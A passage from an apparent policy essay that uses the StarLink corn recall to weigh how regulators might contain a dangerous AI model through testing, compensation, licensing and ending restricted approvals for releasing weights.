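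CDC couldn't completely rule out an allergy. Some people with food allergies have no detectable antibodies of this kind, and CDC had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C to check the test against. EPA's advisers concluded in 2001 that Cry9C had a medium likelihood of being an allergen, but that the small amounts in food were unlikely to cause allergies. By 2008 EPA still knew of no report that reliably linked an allergic reaction to the protein.

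Mixing StarLink with ordinary corn had spread it widely but also diluted it. EPA estimated in 2000 that 99.9% of Americans ate less than 57 micrograms of Cry9C a day. By 2006 the corresponding estimate, from a consultant to Aventis's successor company, was about 0.007 micrograms. The methods differed, but EPA attributed most of the drop to the clean-up.

### Which responses would work for AI

A copied AI model does not dwindle or become diluted over time. Corn is used up when someone eats it, but a model's weights are unchanged after a million requests. Cancelling StarLink's registration worked partly because it cut off the supply of new seed, which growers needed each spring. A model needs no such resupply, and anyone with a copy can supply more copies. Taking down the developer's download page therefore does much less than stopping Aventis's seed sales did.

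The buy-back has no close counterpart for AI models either, because someone who sells a file can keep a copy, whereas a farmer who sold StarLink corn to the government no longer had it. A government could pay businesses to replace a dangerous model, which would help companies such as DoorDash that need months to remove one from their systems. But the government would be paying for their cooperation and could not be sure that every copy was gone.

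Testing would work better, at least where companies or agencies handle other people's models. Cloud companies, download sites and government buyers could check for a banned model much as mills tested corn for StarLink. Large models need costly hardware, so many users would have to rent it from a cloud company. But model fingerprints are much less reliable than test strips, and they can't identify a distilled model. Inspectors could test for the dangerous ability itself, though this would take more time and skill.

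Even a perfect test would miss private copies of a model. Corn usually had to pass through an elevator or a mill before it reached the public, so it could be tested there whether or not the farmer had followed the rules. But an attacker can run a model on a private machine and use the results without showing the model to anyone.

Compensation is the easiest response to apply to AI because the authority only has to find whoever must pay, rather than every copy of the product. Aventis was a large, identifiable company, and the registration had made it answerable for its customers. A licence for AI could impose a similar duty on the developer and require insurance before release, because a small developer might be unable to pay. But nobody would insure a developer against every possible catastrophe, and money is a worse remedy for deaths in an epidemic than for lost corn sales.

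In some ways, AI is easier to control than corn. StarLink reached farmers and food companies that had never chosen it, through pollen and mixed grain. A model doesn't spread into a company's software on its own, although a supplier may include one without telling its customers. A company that wants to obey an order can usually find and delete its own copies without sorting them from millions of harmless ones. A host can also switch off its model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Aventis could not have removed StarLink from farmers' fields that quickly, even if it had complied fully.

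### The end of split approvals

On 7 March 2001 EPA announced that it would no longer grant split approvals, which allowed a genetically modified crop in animal feed but not in human food. BIO (2001), the biotechnology industry's trade association, supported the decision and had called for an end to split approvals the previous September. The companies had reason to agree, since one restricted product had disrupted the whole corn market.

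EPA's new policy was to judge a crop by the uses the agency couldn't prevent as well as those it permitted. Under a similar policy for AI, an authority would not approve publishing a model's weights "for research only" unless it would also accept their use by people who ignore that restriction. People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights could ignore Meta's research-only licence. Restricted approval makes more sense for a hosted model such as Mythos 5, because the host can refuse access to anyone the approval doesn't cover.

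A drawback of the stricter policy is that EPA would have had to refuse StarLink, which it thought useful to farmers and which apparently made nobody ill. Taylor and Tick also question whether the law clearly allowed EPA to reject a safe animal feed because it might end up in human food. They point out that a future crop might contain something valuable to animals but undesirable for people, and ask how sure regulators should be that it would stay out of human food before approving it.

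They raise two possible conditions for such cases: a working system for keeping the crop separate, and a practical test regulators can use to detect it. Bucchini and Goldman likewise want developers to provide valid tests. EPA had approved StarLink without either safeguard. An AI developer that wants to send weights to a few customers could face similar conditions. Before the first transfer, it would have to show that outside experts had tested each customer's security and that investigators could trace a leaked copy to its source.
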